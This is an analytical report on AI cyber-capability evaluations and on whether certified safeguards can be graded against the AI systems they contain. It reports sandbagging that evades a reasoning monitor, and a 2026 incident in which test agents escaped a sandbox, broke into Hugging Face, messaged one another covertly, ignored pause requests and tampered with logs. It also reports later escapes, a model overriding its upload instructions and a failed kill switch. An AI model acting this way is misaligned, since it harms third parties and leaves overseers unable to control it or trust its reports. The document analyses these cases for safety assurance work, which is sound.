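Observers disagree about whether progress has accelerated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend too. Meserole, who heads an industry body funded by AI developers, told the US Congress in June that the new models were on trend, relying mainly on a software engineering test. Forecasters had predicted a score of 87% on that test for early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at that point, and Mythos Preview later reached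 93%. AISI's measure is better suited to the question, because a score that stops at 100% can't show much acceleration near the top. Even without acceleration, steady doubling would exhaust a fixed set of tasks.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Both a laboratory's score for a product and a test of an AI model can make the situation look safer than it is. The score is an upper bound on the product's resistance, and the test result is a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone else may get better performance from the model.

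Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, for instance by giving it better tools or more compute, or by using a version without trained refusals. AISI limits each task in its task-length measurements to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. On its cyber ranges, it has allowed 100 million tokens and expects that more would still help. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in the performance of seven models released up to February 2026, as each tenfold increase in compute brought a roughly similar gain.

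The test set-up can change the conclusion. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts saw the same model break a hardened operating system within 12 hours, as well as the browser. They had given it web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The targets also differed, so web access and the extra agents may not explain all of the difference in results.

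Safety precautions can limit elicitation. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber test to match the tools a real attacker would have, and some of them acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's response, including tighter controls on internet access. These controls were necessary, but a test may understate what a model can do if it gives the model less access than a real attacker would have.

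### Deliberate underperformance and safety margins

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Common Criteria evaluators don't face this problem because they carry out the attacks themselves. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.

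These experiments show that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, not that it does so unprompted. But the research organisation Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting, so the model often recognises a test. The possibility of sandbagging casts doubt on Astra's failures, though not on successes such as Zero Energy, and failures are the results a developer would cite to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

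Developers can allow for some of this uncertainty with a safety margin. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in some of its biology tests, because a refusal may hide knowledge. On one test, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, past the warning threshold of 80%. The adjustment may overcorrect for refusals, but it doesn't account for weak tools or sandbagging.

Developers can also add a margin by acting before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it strengthened its safeguards before confirming in September that it was.

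A margin can also be a fixed distance below the dangerous level. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model can complete tasks a quarter as long as those the developer considers dangerous. Task length would then have to double twice to reach the dangerous level, which would take 16 months at AISI's November 2025 rate but about 9 months at its February 2026 rate. A margin that seems large enough when the developer sets it could therefore be too small if progress speeds up before the safeguards are ready.

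### Whether capability scores miss the real risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object that a capability test covers only part of a risk assessment. The test identifies a possible harm and helps estimate how often attacks would succeed, but it provides little information about how many attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do. In their view, attackers adopt a tool if it saves money, reaches more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

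Their main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, although a sharp rise might have been expected after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because language models write convincing emails cheaply. Another group saw its count fall suddenly that year and attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing emails was probably not what held scammers back. Some scammers may even prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people answer them.

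This evidence is now old. By June 2026, Meserole could cite state-linked attackers using AI agents at many stages of their operations, and unskilled criminals selling AI-generated ransomware. But wider use doesn't show how often attacks succeed or what they cost, so the objection still applies to treating a test score as a measure of risk.

Evaluators can reply that a conditional claim, like the one in a product certificate, requires only an upper bound on the model's ability in a given deployment, not those quantities.

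The reply is logically sound, but capability tests provide only lower bounds on what a model can do. The phishing example also shows that a test can measure the wrong skill. A model that failed a test of writing convincing emails might still suit a scammer who wanted clumsy ones. To support a claim of inability, evaluators would have to show that the attack requires the tested skill and that better elicitation would not have revealed that skill in the model. If the concern is a person using the model, the claim also has to cover the two working together, which AISI didn't measure on Zero Energy.

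### How long a measurement stays valid

A product certificate issued in 2025 may be valid until 2030. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every 8 months over those five years, it would grow about 180-fold. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 7,000-fold. Neither extrapolation is reliable over five years, but even the slower rate would leave a capability measurement badly out of date before the certificate expired.

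A measurement applies to one version of a model, and versions change faster than certified products usually do. A newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, was the first model to complete AISI's industrial range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

An unchanged model can also become more capable in practice when somebody builds better software around it or buys more computing power. A developer who relies on a low score would therefore have to repeat the test for each new version and whenever the tools improve. Measurements of closed models also indicate which capabilities others will soon have. AISI found that the best open-weight model in June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured earlier.

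## Whether assurance levels can be tied to the capability of the AI they cover

A certificate grades how strong an attacker a product resists, and tests can roughly grade how strong an attacker an AI system is. Joining the two would let a developer certify the safeguards around an AI system against that same system. The argument goes like this:

1. Tests show that the system's ability as an attacker is at most C.
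2. Its safeguards resist every attacker with ability up to C plus a margin.
3. The system's ability stays within that margin while the certificate is valid.
4. Any attempt to get past the safeguards therefore fails, so the system is safe whatever its propensity to try.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from everything else. In tests, the agent completes attacks worth up to 13 points in the general Common Criteria table. A laboratory attacks the sandbox, and the easiest attack that works scores 20. The agent would have to gain seven points before it could escape, so until then the company doesn't need to know whether the agent would try.

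### Why developers would want such an argument

If no attempt can succeed, the chance of an attempt does not matter. The argument is therefore a kind of inability argument, a safety case argument that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried.

The simplest inability argument concerns the model alone. A model that can't find software flaws won't break into a bank that way, wherever it runs. Developers of leading models can no longer argue this about cyberattacks. The capability-ceiling argument allows the model to be dangerous as long as the safeguards are stronger, but it requires measuring both on the same scale.

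Direct evidence about propensity is hard to get because the worrying behaviour may be rare. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives one failure in a million demands as an example of what "rarely" might mean for an assured system. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about three million tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of containing no such incident.

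Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can understand and check. In the purest version, the assurance case does not rely on the AI behaving well. The capability-ceiling argument is meant to do the same. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the surrounding systems, or guards, can detect errors only if their requirements are well defined. For example, "no connection to the internet" is well defined and much easier to check than "no misleading advice".

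Developers already tie safeguards to capability in their safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum explains that thresholds based on risk would be more direct but are hard to apply reliably, while thresholds based on computing power are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. They determine when a developer adds safeguards, but they don't show that those safeguards would hold against the model. Several policies refer to attacks on "hardened" or "state of the art" defences, and the Forum found little agreement on what those terms mean.

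No outside body awards the grade either. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### Models that broke into real companies during tests

In July 2026, several OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion. The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit software to retrieve hidden text. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests and left off its usual safeguards.

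According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. Copies of the model that were stuck on their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. Over several days, they gained control of many Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and compromised part of OpenAI's own research network.

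Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Most agents already had the hidden text but continued because they believed the scoring software also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

Anthropic found its three incidents when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been given ordinary capture-the-flag exercises, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of three organisations.

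In OpenAI's case, the agents that took part trespassed deliberately, though apparently without any wish to harm the victim. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead. One stopped over this concern, then resumed when another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary of the outside investigation, that the agents also tried to tamper with logs.

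Grading such a violator by motive would understate the protection needed. IEC 62443 assigns casual or coincidental violations to SL 1, its lowest level of protection, and a plant owner who asked only whether the agents were hostile to the plant might choose that level. The agents' skills and resources would call for SL 3 or SL 4. The capability-ceiling argument avoids this error because it grades the safeguards by what the system can do, regardless of why it might do it.

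The independent evidence covers only part of the agents' unapproved activity. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), although OpenAI's own timeline of the activity runs from 12 May to 19 July.

### Whether failed tests reveal a ceiling

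ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198, and the agents that broke into real companies were the ones that failed the exercises. An evaluator would naturally have looked for the limit of the models' capability among these unsolved tasks.

Some of those tasks may have no solution, so failing them proves little. The capability-ceiling argument requires an upper bound on what the model could do to any part of its safeguards, and even failure on a solvable task doesn't establish one.

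A defender of the argument could give up the general scale and test the model directly against the sandbox that will hold it. This is a better test because nobody has to convert a score on browser flaws into a prediction about sandboxes. But the result applies only to that sandbox with those settings. The developer also loses the convenience of a certificate, which is supposed to give a buyer some information about attackers the laboratory never encountered.

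A developer that can't establish an upper limit on its AI's capability can assume the worst, as OpenAI did when it tightened its security before knowing whether Astra was Critical. This was prudent, but it doesn't solve the problem, because Critical has no upper limit, and neither does the top range of the Common Criteria table. If C could be anywhere in an open range, no safeguard can be tested against "C plus a margin".

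### The score of an attacker who already works there

Suppose a developer keeps its software-signing keys on a certified server. The easiest attack the laboratory found takes an outside expert up to a month and requires sensitive internal documents, moderate access and specialised equipment. This attack scores 25 points, so the server meets AVA_VAN.5 and resists attackers with High attack potential.

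The developer then gives an AI agent a job inside the network. The agent can already read the documents, and it has an account with access to the server.

| Factor | Outside expert | Agent inside, at a human expert's pace | Agent inside, finishing within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 | 0 |
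| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25** | **14** | **4** |
| **Highest level met** | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.3 | None |

At 14 points, the server resists only Enhanced-Basic attackers. The last column gives no points for expertise, because the agent already has it and doesn't need to hire anyone. That leaves only the points for equipment, and if the equipment is software the agent can write, the total is zero.

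A certification body could fairly object that the original 25 points are still correct, because they measure what an outsider needs and the security target may have assumed that everybody with inside access was trustworthy. Under that assumption, the certificate doesn't apply to the agent, and the developer would need a new evaluation that includes the agent as a possible attacker.

Even if the developer hardened the server so much that the attack took the agent more than six months instead of a day, elapsed time would add only 19 points. The total would be 23, two short of AVA_VAN.5. Removing the agent's access would help far more, because it could rule out the attack altogether.

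Keeping the internal documents secret may help less than their 7 points suggest. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code.

The insider score also leaves out any harm the agent can do within its permissions. A coding agent can put a subtle flaw into the software it was asked to write, and an agent that manages a mailbox can send a damaging email. Neither has to defeat a safeguard, so there is no attack to score. The claim that a system is "safe whatever its propensity" can therefore cover only harms that would require it to exceed its permissions. The developer can reduce this gap by requiring a second approval for serious actions, but the approver must be able to tell a bad action from a good one.

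### Evaluators who are weaker than the attacker

If the AI system is better than the laboratory at finding attacks, the laboratory's score overstates what the safeguards can withstand, and nobody there will notice. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws.

The obvious reply is to have the strongest models do the testing, as OpenAI did after the incident. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that its testing agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its strongest models were testing the containment continually.

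Testing with AI models is a large improvement on using human testers alone. The models can have the source code, full access and as much computing power as the company will pay for, and engineers can repair each flaw before another model uses it. The testers also found three kinds of weakness in an environment that engineers had just spent weeks strengthening, which is good evidence that they were trying.

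Testing is weaker evidence about the flaws that remain after repairs. If testers make 10,000 independent attempts after the repairs and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3 in 10,000. But the safety argument is meant to hold however likely the system is to attempt an escape, so the developer has to assume an attempt in every session. Over a million sessions, a chance just under that limit would produce almost 300 escapes. The testers therefore need to make about as many attempts as the system could, which is expensive when the system is a model that runs all day for millions of users.

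Using models as testers also makes propensity matter again. A model that deliberately underperforms might not report a flaw it finds, and the developer would take the lack of a report as a sign of strong safeguards. Engineers could plant known flaws and check whether the tester reports them. This would catch a tester that made little effort, but a model that recognised the planted flaws could report those and withhold the rest. Using models from a different developer, or having human specialists work alongside the models, would make such a failure less likely. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use its models to test its defences.

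### Copies that share their discoveries

Wijk and her colleagues studied a large group of agents. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the July incident, and within four hours they had worked out a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, but they found an unapproved way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI believes that pooling their work let them achieve far more than any single agent might have.

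The number of agents alone affects the risk of a breakout. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking out and 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

Sharing makes a bigger difference when an attack has several steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each agent has a 5% chance of solving any one of them:

| Who attacks | Chance that somebody completes all four steps |
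|---|---|
| One agent | About 1 in 160,000 |
| 1,200 agents that cannot communicate | About 0.75% |
| 1,200 agents that share every solved step | Almost certain |

Each agent in the last row is no more capable than the single agent in the first. The numbers are invented, and real steps are seldom so independent, but they show how an accurate test of one agent can still be useless as an upper limit on what a deployment can do.

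The Common Criteria table is poorly suited to rating copies of an AI that work together. Moving from one expert to several adds at most 2 points for expertise, while dividing the work shortens the elapsed time, which lowers the score. An evaluator could instead grade the whole deployment, including the number of copies and the channels between them, and let the copies cooperate during the test.

A developer might instead certify that the copies can't communicate. But blocking communication is itself a safeguard, and it has to hold against the agents too. OpenAI's testing agents found ways around it in October, three months after the company learned of the problem. The July agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, so a deployment's ability probably lies between that of one agent and that of an ideal team of 1,200.

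### A threat that grows with each release

OpenAI gives a small example, from July 2026, of a new model becoming too capable for its safeguards. The model was working on a harmless research task and had been told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The task's own instructions called for a public upload, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox was supposed to block the upload, but the model spent an hour finding a flaw and used it to upload the results. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

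OpenAI describes the earlier models as less persistent, so part of the change may have been in propensity rather than skill. Either way, the developer had a sandbox that worked with one release and failed with the next, though nobody had altered it or set out to attack it.

The margin in the argument is meant to cover this growth. Suppose a model can carry out attacks that would take an expert a week, using public information, unlimited access and an ordinary computer. Those attacks score 7 points (1 for time and 6 for expertise), which is rated Basic. If the evaluation takes six months and the certificate is valid for a year, the margin has to last 18 months.

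| Time for task length to double | Growth in 18 months | Length of attack at the end | Score | Level the safeguards need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.8-fold | About 5 weeks | 13 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 4.7 months | 14-fold | About 14 weeks | 19 | AVA_VAN.4 |

The two doubling times are the AI Security Institute's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026. Both rows assume that progress is smooth and that the agent gets no new tools, colleagues or inside access.

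A better certificate would expire when the system changes, whatever the date. It could lapse with each new model version, or when a regularly measured score passes a fixed limit. This suits models that a company has finished and released, but it works less well during training, when the model is still changing. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents, and attempts to probe the limits of their environment, became more frequent during a single training run that contributed to the July model. Somebody would have to repeat the measurement during the run and stop training when the score reached the limit.

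### When no safeguard reaches the required grade

An ordinary product that fails its evaluation doesn't get a certificate, and the maker can fix it or sell it without one. But continuing to run an AI system that might break out of its own safeguards is part of the danger, so the consistent response is to stop running it until the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI has partly tied assurance levels to the capability of its models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted research in which its leading models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then examined each workload before letting it resume. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, and in mid-August a significant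 number of Astra workloads were still waiting for stronger protection.

On 20 September, not long after the restricted training environment was strengthened, an internal research model got out of it and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. This second escape is probably the best single piece of evidence against the claim that current safeguards resist the models they are meant to contain, because it happened after a serious effort to strengthen them.

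By November, OpenAI had cut off its frontier training from the live internet, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Going offline aims for the "none" level of access in the points table. This is stronger than adding another layer of filtering, but it suits training and some research far better than a released product, because few customers would pay for an agent that can't reach anything.

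Monitoring can also limit the time an attacker has, since an attack that needs fifteen hours will fail if someone reliably stops it after one. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't rule out danger in another 30. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI estimates that its later system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it had improved the monitors with hindsight, so the estimate may be too favorable. An alarm also has to reach someone who understands it. One of OpenAI's teams saw unapproved messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what those signs meant.

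If none of this reaches the grade, the developer has to rely partly on the system's propensity, which can at least be reduced. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT service. A safety case could then combine two modest claims. If a model attempts a break-in once in 10,000 sessions, and 1% of attempts succeed, there is one success in a million sessions, which is still one a day for a service with a million sessions a day.

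Multiplying average rates can also understate the risk. In July, the agents that did most of the damage were using extremely high reasoning effort on tasks they couldn't solve. Long effort made them more likely both to look for a forbidden route and to find one. A safety case would need the success rate for those sessions, because a rate averaged over easier ones would be too low.

OpenAI now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The company hasn't said what grade of attacker its containment should resist. Without a stated grade, an outside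 reviewer can check whether OpenAI did what it promised, but has no agreed threshold for judging the containment inadequate.
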